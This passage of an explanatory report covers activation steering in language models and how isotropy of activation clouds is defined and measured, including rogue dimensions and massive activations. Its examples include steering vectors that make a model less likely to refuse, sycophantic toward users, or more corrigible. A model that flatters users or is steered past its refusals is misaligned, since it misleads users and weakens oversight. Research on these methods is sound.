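# The isotropy assumption in language-model activation geometry and when it fails for steering

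## Activations, steering vectors and covariance

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing what a language model writes by editing its internal state while it runs, without changing its weights. An engineer adds a fixed vector to the numbers the model has computed at some layer, to make the text that follows friendlier, for example, or to make the model less likely to refuse a request. Researchers use the technique to control models and to test theories about them. If a direction inside a model represents honesty, adding a vector along it should change how honest the output is.

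Common ways of building a steering vector, choosing its length and judging its effect tend to treat all directions in the model's activation space alike, so a step of a given length counts the same in any direction. This is the isotropy assumption. Understanding what depends on this assumption requires some knowledge of where the vector comes from and what it acts on, along with a little statistics, nearly all of which can be explained in two dimensions.

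### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Its layers then revise these vectors in sequence. An activation h is the vector for one token at one layer. It is a list of d numbers, and so a point in d-dimensional space. The activations from many texts form a cloud of points.

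Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector for a token the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and puts its result back by addition, so it never overwrites what was there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the two additions that make up one layer, which in the notation used here are

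h_mid = h_old + Attention(h_old)

h_new = h_mid + FeedForward(h_mid)

The attention block brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on one token at a time. In modern models, each block first rescales its own copy of the input to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. This description is still standard. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), for example, starts from the same equations.

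The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in early steering work, has 1,600. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. That paper also explains that many experiments measure activations at the last token because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input.

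Everything in the stream arrives by addition, so later layers process a vector that an engineer adds by hand the same way as one that an earlier layer produced. The added vector also tends to persist unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues infer from this linear structure that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would give the same model. The individual coordinates of h therefore need not mean anything, and traits, if this space represents them at all, may lie along any direction.

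### Building and adding a steering vector

The usual steering rule is

h → h + αv

where v is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. A negative α pushes the other way. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, describe this additive rule as the commonly used one, and most of the variety among methods lies in how they obtain v.

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition (ActAdd), which computes v from a single pair of prompts. For the pair "Love" and "Hate", v is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate" at a chosen layer. With this vector added, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues,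 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages such differences over a dataset of pairs, often hundreds, to reduce the noise from any one pair.

Take sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the merits of what the user has said. The CAA recipe begins with multiple-choice questions that have two answers, one sycophantic and one not. For each question the experimenter writes two prompts, identical except for the last letter: one ends with the letter of the sycophantic answer, the other with the letter of its rival. The model processes both, and the experimenter records the residual stream at the answer letter, at one layer. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes most of what the prompts have in common, such as the topic and the wording. Averaging over n pairs gives

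δ = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

(The Σᵢ here is an ordinary sum.) The second form explains the name "difference in means". It also shows that pairing is a convenience, because δ would be the same if the same prompts were paired differently. The subtraction cannot remove other systematic differences between the two groups. One such difference could be the answer letter, since Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the last token was "A" or "B". If the sycophantic answer were "A" more often than "B", δ would include some of that separation.

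To steer, one sets v = δ and adds αv at the chosen layer, in CAA at every token position after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat what it thought of eating only dessert for all meals. With the sycophancy vector applied at layer 13, the model called the diet a great idea at α = 2 and declined to recommend it at α = −2. GPT-4 then rated the sycophancy of the model's answers to 50 open-ended questions on a scale that runs to 10. The average rating was 0.58 without steering, 1.26 with the vector added and 0.26 with it subtracted.

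The same method has less effect in other settings. In the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer on multiple-choice questions from 0.63 to 0.60, while adding a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of multipliers because larger ones degraded the text, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers.

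### Probes and the difference between reading and steering

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the same kind of labelled activations. Training finds a vector w, called the readout direction, and a threshold such that the projection wᵀh tends to be above the threshold when the trait is present and below it when the trait is absent. The threshold defines a flat boundary between the two groups, perpendicular to w. Unlike a steering vector, a probe does not change the activation, so it does not affect what the later layers compute.

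People often use w as a steering vector anyway, and it sometimes works, but there is no guarantee that it will. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, an accurate probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels but gives no evidence that the model uses the information. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle and used probes on its activations to predict whether the final answer would be correct. By the end of the reasoning, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet adding the probe directions to the activations did not consistently improve the answers, and neither did adding mean-difference vectors or vectors that the researchers optimised directly for the purpose.

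Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. From layer 5 onwards, its activations perfectly separated questions about real entities from questions about invented ones. The difference in means captured that separation, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in code-formatting marks, they found one direction that both detected the behaviour and controlled it. Whether a direction that detects a behaviour can also control it therefore varies from case to case. Shafran and Geva, who worked with 50 concepts in four larger models, likewise found that probes often pick out directions with little causal effect.

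None of these results shows by itself that steering fails because of the shape of the activation cloud. A direction may fail because it reflects an incidental feature of the prompts, or because later layers don't use it. But shape is a plausible cause, and this hypothesis can be stated exactly.

### The shape of a cloud in two dimensions

Suppose a model had only two dimensions, so that its activations were dots on a sheet of paper. The mean μ is the centre of the dots. Their spread around it can differ from one direction to another, and to find the spread along a particular direction one takes a vector u of length 1, projects each dot onto it, and computes the variance of the resulting numbers. Each number is uᵀ(h − μ), and averaging its square gives

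variance along u = uᵀΣu, where Σ = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ]

and E means the average over the cloud. Σ is the covariance matrix. It has d rows and d columns, and once one has it, the variance along any direction whatever takes a single multiplication.

Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, a set of explanatory notes on neural-network activations, uses a made-up cloud with the covariance

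Σ = [[0.9, −0.8], [−0.8, 3.5]]

The diagonal entries are the variances along the two coordinate axes: 0.9 horizontally and 3.5 vertically. The off-diagonal entry, −0.8, indicates a tilt. Dots further to the right tend to sit lower down. Its effect appears as soon as u points along a diagonal. Along the direction that rises to the right, uᵀΣu is 1.4, and along the one that falls to the right it is 3.0, although both make the same 45-degree angle with the axes. (In practice one has to estimate Σ from a sample. From 800 random dots Feucht got 0.95, −0.88 and 3.43 for the three distinct entries, which is near the truth without hitting it.)

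A contour around the densest part of this cloud is an ellipse. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions that Σ stretches without turning, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. For Feucht's matrix, the eigenvalues are about 3.73 and 0.67. The long axis leans about 16 degrees from the vertical, and the short axis is perpendicular to it. Variance is greatest along the long axis and least along the short one. The ratio of the larger eigenvalue to the smaller, about 5.5, is the condition number κ, which would be 1 for a circle. Rotating the cloud changes the entries of Σ but not the eigenvalues or κ, so these are the quantities to look at in a space where individual coordinates may not mean anything.

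Steering involves two clouds of activations, one with the trait and one without, and δ is the vector from the mean of the second to the mean of the first. Σ is the covariance within a class, measured around that class's own mean, because pooling the two classes would count the gap between their means as variance. Adding the same αv to every point in a cloud moves its mean from μ to μ + αv and leaves its covariance Σ unchanged. If v = δ and α = 1, the mean of the trait-free cloud moves to the mean of the other. If α = 3, it overshoots by twice the gap. Whether that overshoot is large depends on how wide the cloud is in the direction of δ.

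### Distance in standard deviations

Mahalanobis distance puts a number on this. It measures how far a point lies from the mean, taking the spread of the cloud as the unit:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Along an axis of the ellipse, the Mahalanobis distance is the raw distance divided by the standard deviation on that axis. In Feucht's cloud, the standard deviations are about 1.93 on the long axis and 0.82 on the short one, so a step of length 2 from the centre covers about 1.0 standard deviations along the long axis and 2.4 along the short one. Feucht's dots follow a normal distribution, so about 58% of them have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the end of the first step, and only about 5% have a larger one than the end of the second. Although the steps are equally long, the first ends at an ordinary place in the cloud and the second ends near its edge.

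Steering experiments usually measure vectors by their Euclidean length. Panickssery and colleagues standardised the lengths of their vectors across behaviours before applying the multipliers, and Nwadike and colleagues scaled every candidate direction to length 1 to compare them fairly. Equal length makes the comparison between two vectors fair if a unit of length is equivalent in both directions.

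Whitening changes the coordinates so that ordinary distance accounts for the covariance of the activations. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) defines it as a linear map z = Wh after which the covariance is the identity matrix, so the variance is 1 in every direction and the coordinates are uncorrelated. W must satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. One solution is W = Σ^(−1/2), called ZCA or Mahalanobis whitening. It rotates the activations so that the principal axes of their distribution line up with the coordinate axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates back. PCA whitening leaves out the last rotation. Kessy and colleagues show that infinitely many choices of W are valid and that they are all related by rotations. Since rotations preserve length, ordinary distance after any of these maps equals Mahalanobis distance before it.

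Whitening makes the cloud round but does not move its centre to the origin. That requires subtracting the mean, a separate step that Kessy and colleagues note is unnecessary for obtaining a white covariance. If Feucht's cloud had its centre at (10, 0), Mahalanobis whitening would turn the ellipse into a circle centred at about (11.7, 1.8). The shared mean would still affect any calculation that measures angles from the origin.

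In a real model the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid with thousands of axes. If it were a ball centered on the origin, every direction would have the same variance, Mahalanobis distance would be raw length divided by a constant, and whitening would change only the unit of measurement. A steering recipe that treats all directions alike would then be safe, at least as far as the spread of the activations goes. This argument does not apply when the activations form a long, thin ellipsoid well away from the origin.

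## What isotropy means and how it is measured

A cloud of activations can differ from a ball centred on the origin by having its centre elsewhere, by having more variance in some directions than in others, or both. Researchers have used "anisotropic" for each of these conditions and for a few related ones, so two papers can agree about what a model's activations look like but disagree about whether the model is isotropic.

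Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, distinguished a non-zero mean from unequal variances across directions. They studied word vectors, which language software used before transformers and which represent each word with one fixed vector. Every set they tested had a non-zero mean and was still far from isotropic after they subtracted it. Later papers often combine the two faults. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, introduce anisotropy as the tendency of token vectors to "concentrate in a narrow cone" and to have high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) even when their content is unrelated. A large enough mean offset produces such a cone whether or not the variances are equal.

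### Five properties under one name

The simplest property is zero mean, E[h] = 0. A second is equal variance in all directions, which means the covariance is Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, define isotropy as equal variance alone and stress that it does not depend on the mean. This report uses their definition and adds zero mean only when referring to isotropy in the strict sense.

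Other authors use isotropy to mean that directions are uniform, so that scaling every activation to length 1 would spread them evenly over the unit sphere. Mu and Viswanath describe an earlier theory of word vectors, by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, that assumes this. Isotropy can also mean that every activation has the same length (norm), so that they all lie on a sphere. This is sometimes called sphericity, which is confusing because statisticians use that word for equal variance.

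If the length of activations does not depend on their direction, uniform directions imply zero mean and equal variance in every direction, because rotating the distribution leaves it unchanged. If activations are longer in one direction than in the opposite one, the mean can be nonzero even though the directions are uniform. Zero mean and equal variance do not imply uniform directions, even when all norms are equal. For example, the four points (±1, ±1) have zero mean, a variance of 1 in every direction and equal norms, but they point in only four directions. Equal norms alone imply none of the other properties, since all the activations could point in nearly the same direction.

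People may confuse these properties because they occur together in a normal distribution with zero mean and Σ = σ²I. Its directions are uniform, and in a high-dimensional space its vectors also have nearly equal norms. In 100 dimensions with σ = 1, the norms are about 10, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. A model's activations need not be normally distributed, so they may have some of these properties without the others.

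The fifth property is isotropy within clusters. The covariance of a whole cloud is the average covariance inside its clusters plus the covariance of the cluster means. For two classes of equal size that share the same Σ, this comes to

Σ_all = Σ + ¼ δδᵀ

Even if each class is a perfect ball, the pooled cloud has extra variance along δ. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that no cloud can both be isotropic and contain well-defined clusters. They adjusted sentence and word vectors to suit four classification tasks. As the clusters grew tighter and further apart, the vectors became less isotropic, with correlations between the clustering and isotropy scores from −0.81 to −0.98. Their conclusion is too strong as a claim about covariance, because a cloud with a tight cluster at each corner of the square above still has equal variances. But the means of k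 clusters differ along at most k − 1 directions, so in a space of thousands of dimensions a few tight clusters do make the variances unequal. Pooling the two classes used in steering can therefore make activations look anisotropic only because the trait is present in half of them.

### The offset and cosine similarity

Two artificial clouds in 100 dimensions show how far the measures can diverge. Both follow a normal distribution.

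- Cloud A has a mean of length 10 and identity covariance, so its variance is 1 in every direction.
- Cloud B has zero mean, a variance of 100 in one direction and a variance of 1 in each of the other 99.

The most common measure is the mean cosine similarity of random pairs. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, write it as

mean cosine = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

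When n is large, this equals the squared length of the average unit vector, so it measures how strongly the directions lean to one side. In a high-dimensional space where lengths do not vary much, it is close to

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

where tr Σ, the trace, is the sum of the variances. In cloud A, two random points have a dot product of about 100, nearly all of it from the shared mean, and each has a squared length of about 200. Their cosine is therefore about 0.5. Someone who took this number as a measure of unequal variance would call cloud A badly anisotropic, although its variances are identical. Rudman and colleagues ran the same check in 10 dimensions, moving the mean of a round cloud away from the origin, and the apparent isotropy fell although the shape had not changed.

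In cloud B the mean cosine is 0 because every point has an equally likely one on the opposite side, so positive and negative cosines cancel. But the typical size of the cosines (root mean square) is about 0.35, compared with 0.1 for a centred ball in 100 dimensions, because the long direction dominates the dot product of most pairs. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) describes this effect in a test for social bias that compares cosines between words, where directions of high variance can make two words look similar and mask a real difference in a direction of low variance. The mean cosine over random pairs does not reveal this problem.

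Rudman and colleagues used 250,000 pairs and found much lower average cosines than earlier studies that had used as few as 1,000. They attribute the difference to sampling noise.

Mu and Viswanath proposed a measure that responds to both faults. For each direction c of length 1 they compute a sum called the partition function, and then compare its extremes:

Z(c) = Σᵢ exp(cᵀhᵢ)

score = min Z(c) / max Z(c)

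If the cloud is the same in every direction, the score is 1. When the exponential is expanded to first order, the score is 1 only if the mean is zero. To second order, the variances must also be equal, so a low score alone is not enough to tell which condition has failed. For normal clouds, the score has an exact form in the limit of many samples. It is exp(−20) for cloud A and exp(−49.5) for cloud B, both practically zero. The score also depends on the unit of length. Dividing every coordinate of cloud B by 100 raises its score to 0.995 without changing its shape.

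No formula gives the minimum and maximum over all directions for real data, so Mu and Viswanath try only the eigenvectors of HᵀH, where H is the matrix with one activation per row. This shortcut adds an error of its own. Rudman and colleagues used it on a tilted two-dimensional cloud and got 0.45, then got 0.67 after rotating the same cloud by 120 degrees.

### Measures of unequal variance

The remaining measures use only the eigenvalues of the covariance, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, so the offset cannot affect them if the experimenter subtracts the mean first. Two of them are

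share of the top component = λ₁ / tr Σ

participation ratio = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²) = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The top component's share of the variance is easy to interpret, and in cloud B it is 100/199, or about one half. But it does not depend on how the rest of the variance is distributed. If all the remaining variance in cloud B lay in a single second direction, the share would be the same.

The participation ratio uses the whole list of eigenvalues. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) describes it as a soft count of dimensions. It equals D when D variances are equal and the rest are zero. Adding one more tiny variance barely changes it but raises the matrix's rank to D + 1. Cloud A has a participation ratio of 100. Cloud B's is 199² / (100² + 99), or about 3.9, although it has some variance in all 100 directions.

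IsoScore looks different at first. Rudman and colleagues rotate the cloud onto its principal axes, collect the variances in a vector, rescale that vector to length √d, measure its distance from the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and convert the result to a scale on which a line scores 0 and a ball scores 1. Working through the algebra gives

IsoScore = (participation ratio − 1) / (d − 1)

This agrees with the paper's own example, which reports 1.61 dimensions in use for points from a two-dimensional cloud with variances 3 and 1. The participation ratio of those variances is 1.6. The two measures therefore carry the same information once d is known.

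Effective rank is another soft count. One common definition turns the variances into shares pᵢ = λᵢ / tr Σ and takes the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Cloud B has an effective rank of 19.7, five times its participation ratio. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, which makes the 99 small variances nearly irrelevant, while the entropy used in the effective rank gives them more weight. Both numbers are valid, but it would be wrong to compare one paper's effective rank with another's participation ratio. A paper's label may also not match the measure it uses. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025), for example, calls a participation ratio computed on a weight matrix the matrix's effective rank.

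The condition number κ, the ratio λ₁ / λ_d, is the only one of these measures that depends directly on the smallest variance. Cloud C, for example, has zero mean, a variance of 1 in 99 directions and a variance of 0.01 in the last. Its condition number is 100, the same as cloud B's, but its participation ratio is 99.0 and its IsoScore is 0.99. Cloud C is almost perfectly isotropic by most measures, even though a step of length 1 in its low-variance direction covers ten standard deviations.

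| Measure | Cloud A (offset) | Cloud B (one long direction) | Cloud C (one thin direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Partition-function score | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²² | 0.61 |
| Share of top component | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 3.9 | 99.0 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Effective rank | 100 | 19.7 | 99.1 |
| Condition number κ | 1 | 100 | 100 |

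Skipping the centring can distort these numbers. If the eigenvalues of E[hhᵀ] are computed without subtracting the mean, cloud A's offset adds a false long direction with an eigenvalue of 101. The top component's share becomes 0.505 and the participation ratio 3.88, which makes cloud A nearly indistinguishable from cloud B. Razzhigaev and colleagues centre their data before computing the share, and also study what happens without centring.

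The other error is to use too few samples. Chun and colleagues show that, for P inputs and Q neurons drawn from a much larger population, the usual estimate obeys roughly

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

If every coordinate of the residual stream is recorded, no neurons are missing and the middle term drops out. Even so, 1,000 samples from a perfectly isotropic distribution in 4,096 dimensions would give a participation ratio of about 804 and an IsoScore of about 0.2 instead of 1. The condition number κ is even less reliable, because with fewer samples than dimensions the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is exactly zero and κ is infinite.

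Isotropy scores omit information that steering depends on, even when they are estimated perfectly. Two balls of equal size with identity covariance, with their centres 19.9 apart, have the same overall covariance as cloud B. They therefore get the same score on every eigenvalue-based measure, although the spread within each ball is perfectly even. Eigenvalues also don't identify the long directions. In cloud B, a gap δ of length 5 is half a standard deviation along the long direction and five standard deviations along any other principal axis, but any single score for the cloud is the same in both cases.

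### The objection from coordinates

Whitening can give any cloud of points equal variance in every direction, as long as it has some variance in each direction to begin with, so isotropy may not be a property of the model at all. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) raised a version of this doubt, noting that cosine similarity is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling but not by other linear changes of coordinates. Cain (2026) extends the doubt to the hidden layers of neural networks in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*.

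Suppose the next step of the network multiplies h by a weight matrix W. Choose any invertible matrix D, replace h with Dh, and replace W with WD⁻¹. The product is the same as before,

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

so the network computes the same function from different-looking activations. Physicists call a freedom of description like this a gauge freedom, and Cain treats whitening as one choice of gauge among many. In a small network that classifies images of digits, the eigenvalues ran from 0.015 to 36.6, and whitening set them all to 1. In a second network, trained on photographs, Cain applied a map that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another. The predictions did not change, but for about 37% of the images the nearest neighbour by cosine did.

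The algebra is right for a network in which a linear map reads h directly, but a transformer normalises h first. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides each activation by a multiple of its length. Rotation preserves length, but stretching changes it by a factor that varies between activations, so no fixed change to W can correct for all of them. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that rotating the whole residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer, with the weights adjusted to match, leaves the outputs identical, as Elhage and colleagues had inferred.

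But rotation changes neither the eigenvalues of Σ nor any cosine, so the rotations that the architecture allows cannot affect isotropy.

Normalisation and training further limit the choice of coordinates. RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that if these gains stay in place, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Folding the gains into the neighbouring weights makes all rotations possible again. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. During training, standard weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that rotations preserve this sum while general linear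 maps do not. Cain acknowledges that normalisation and residual pathways may restrict the choice of gauge in larger transformers.

The objection does hold in some parts of a transformer. Attention compares a query vector with a key vector by a dot product, so one can stretch the queries and shrink the keys to match without changing the result. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that cosines and lengths among keys are not properties of the function the model computes. Rotary position encoding, which many models use, reduces this freedom but does not remove it. At the output, the final vector and the matrix that turns it into token scores can be adjusted against each other in a similar way, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to put both in one shared space. Anisotropy measured at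 these points needs more caution than anisotropy in the residual stream.

Even if the residual stream could be stretched freely, whitening would only move the unevenness from the activations to the later layers' response to them. Suppose that, for cloud B, the later layers respond equally to a unit step in any direction. Whitening divides the long coordinate by 10, so the weights applied to it must grow by a factor of 10 to keep the function the same. The cloud is now round, but a unit step in the formerly long direction has ten times the effect of a unit step in any other.

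The general statement uses the output-sensitivity matrix G, which gives the effect of a small step s on the next-token predictions as sᵀGs. A change of coordinates D acts on the two matrices in opposite ways:

Σ → DΣDᵀ

G → D⁻ᵀGD⁻¹

Their product changes from ΣG to D(ΣG)D⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. For cloud B with G = I, these eigenvalues are 100, 1, …, 1 in every coordinate system. They would all be equal only if G were proportional to Σ⁻¹, meaning that the model was least sensitive in the directions where its activations vary most. In that case, whitening would make both Σ and G proportional to the identity, and the objection would be correct. We would have to measure a real model to know how close it comes to this case.

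Yao and colleagues also consider the reply that training produces one particular set of weights, and that their geometry is a fact even if other weights might have done the same job. They accept this reply on the condition that anyone generalising beyond that model shows that the geometry is stable across training runs. The condition is mild for steering, because an engineer steers a specific model.

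Their analysis also distinguishes the parts of a steering recipe that depend on coordinates from those that do not. Differences between activations transform as v → Dv, so adding δ is the same edit in any coordinate system. Readout directions transform as w → D⁻ᵀw. Whitening cloud B turns a probe direction with entries (1, 1, 0, …, 0) into (10, 1, 0, …, 0), and adding this to the whitened activations is equivalent to adding (100, 1, 0, …, 0) to the original ones. Steering with a probe's weights therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, as does scaling steering vectors to equal length or comparing them by cosine.

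## How activations in language models are spread

Activations in real models have a shared offset and unequal variances across directions. The size of each departure from isotropy depends on the model, the layer, and the tokens sampled. In many models, the first token of a prompt has such a long activation vector that including it makes a middle layer's activations look almost one-dimensional.

### The narrow cone and the rogue dimensions

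In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh measured the mean cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in language models such as GPT-2. In GPT-2's final layer the mean was close to 1, so the activations seemed to occupy a narrow cone (recounted in Timkey and van Schijndel, *All Bark and No Bite*, 2021). Gao and colleagues, working on machine translation, also described a similar degeneration in 2019.

Two studies from 2021 complicated this picture. Cai and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the long axes of a cloud, and saw isolated clusters that were isotropic inside as well as cones. Timkey and van Schijndel asked which coordinates the high cosines came from. A cosine is a sum over coordinates,

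cos(h, h′) = Σᵢ hᵢh′ᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

so the mean cosine splits exactly into one contribution per coordinate. They computed these contributions for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates each. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, where the mean cosine was 0.89 and 0.98, a single coordinate supplied at least 99% of it. In the two most anisotropic layers of each of the other models, the leading coordinate supplied between 27% and 88%. Timkey and van Schijndel named such coordinates rogue dimensions. Two older sets of word vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe, had mean cosines of only 0.10 to 0.13, and no coordinate dominated them.

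Rogue dimensions have means far from zero. In XLNet's last layer, the leading one had a mean of 180, while the other coordinates had a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. If its value were the same for every token, it would raise all the cosines and leave the ranking of pairs mostly intact. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by deleting the leading coordinates and measuring how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. With one coordinate deleted, the new cosines explained 3% in XLNet's last layer and 5% in BERT's layer 11. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. The rogue dimensions therefore contribute variance as well as an offset. In the embedding layers of these three models, deleting five coordinates had almost no effect.

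Timkey and van Schijndel then set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. These dominant coordinates, called rogue dimensions, correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Two tokens in these layers can therefore have a high cosine similarity mainly because they agree on a few coordinates, even though those coordinates don't have a correspondingly large effect on the output.

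The extreme values line up with single coordinates, which is a little surprising because the linear structure of the residual stream has no preferred coordinate. One possible source of the preference is the normalisation layers, which have a separate learned gain for each coordinate.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a more extreme pattern, in which individual coordinates of the vector h are far larger than most others in the same layer. They call one coordinate at one token an "activation", and loosely define it as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer.

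In LLaMA2-7B, short test sentences produced about 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four were massive. The largest was around 2,000, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they appeared in two other coordinates and only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they reached 7,100 and also appeared at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". Massive activations appear suddenly, at layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, and stay nearly constant until the last few layers.

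Outlier features, described earlier by Dettmers and colleagues, are easy to confuse with massive activations. An outlier feature is a coordinate that is large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. The difference matters when estimating a covariance, because leaving a few tokens out of the sample removes massive activations but not outlier features. XLNet's rogue dimension resembles an outlier feature in this respect. Its mean was 180 in a sample of 128-token sequences, where fewer than 1% of tokens came first in their sequence.

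Massive activations barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its accuracy on a set of question-answering tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead changed neither result noticeably, so the model depends on them only as constants.

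The constants play a role in attention. The weights that a token gives to itself and earlier tokens must sum to 1, even when none of those tokens is useful. Many attention heads put most of the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on exactly the tokens with massive activations. The sink token contributes very little to the head's output, so attending to it has almost no effect.

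### How much of the variance comes from the first token

One long vector can dominate the variance of a whole prompt. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, derive a bound. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and a the average squared cosine between the first activation and the others, weighted by squared length. Then

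share of the top component ≥ (M + aR) / (M + R)

Projecting every activation onto the direction of the first one captures M + aR. The top component captures at least as much as any other direction, which proves the bound. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and every activation except the first has length 1. If the first activation has length 1,000, the top component holds at least 99.9% of the total, even when a = 0. The bound falls to 91% if the first activation has length 100, and to only 9% if it has length 10.

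Here the share refers to squared lengths measured from the origin, because the paper does not subtract the mean. Subtracting it would make little difference to this example, because that cancels an offset shared by all tokens but removes only a thousandth of what one exceptional token in a thousand contributes.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the first token through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. At the layers where the length of the token's activation vector jumped to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its earlier scale, the entropy of the component shares collapsed. Layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had a correlation of −0.9. The same pattern appeared on single prompts in LLaMA3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT OSS 120B, which has a built-in way for each attention head to attend to nothing. It also appears in Gemma 7B, but there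 the other tokens' vectors shrink instead of the first token's growing.

To test causation, they deleted one early feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The token's activation vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The size of this recovery is unclear because the paper labels the entropy as normalised in its figures but gives it in bits in its text. If the entropy is normalised to a maximum of 1, a value of 0.5 in a 200-token prompt corresponds to an effective rank of about 14. If it is in bits, the effective rank is 1.4 and the layer is still nearly one-dimensional. The deletion also changes the input to every later layer, so the result is not equivalent to measuring the normal model's spectrum without the first token.

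In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded activations at individual words in English sentences and counted the principal components needed to reach a given share of the variance. If the activations were isotropic, 50% of the variance would take 50% of the dimensions, and 90% would take 90%.

| Model | Dimensions | Middle layer: components for 50% / 70% / 90% | Last layer: components for 50% / 70% / 90% |
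|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 100 / 212 / 451 | 88 / 192 / 446 |
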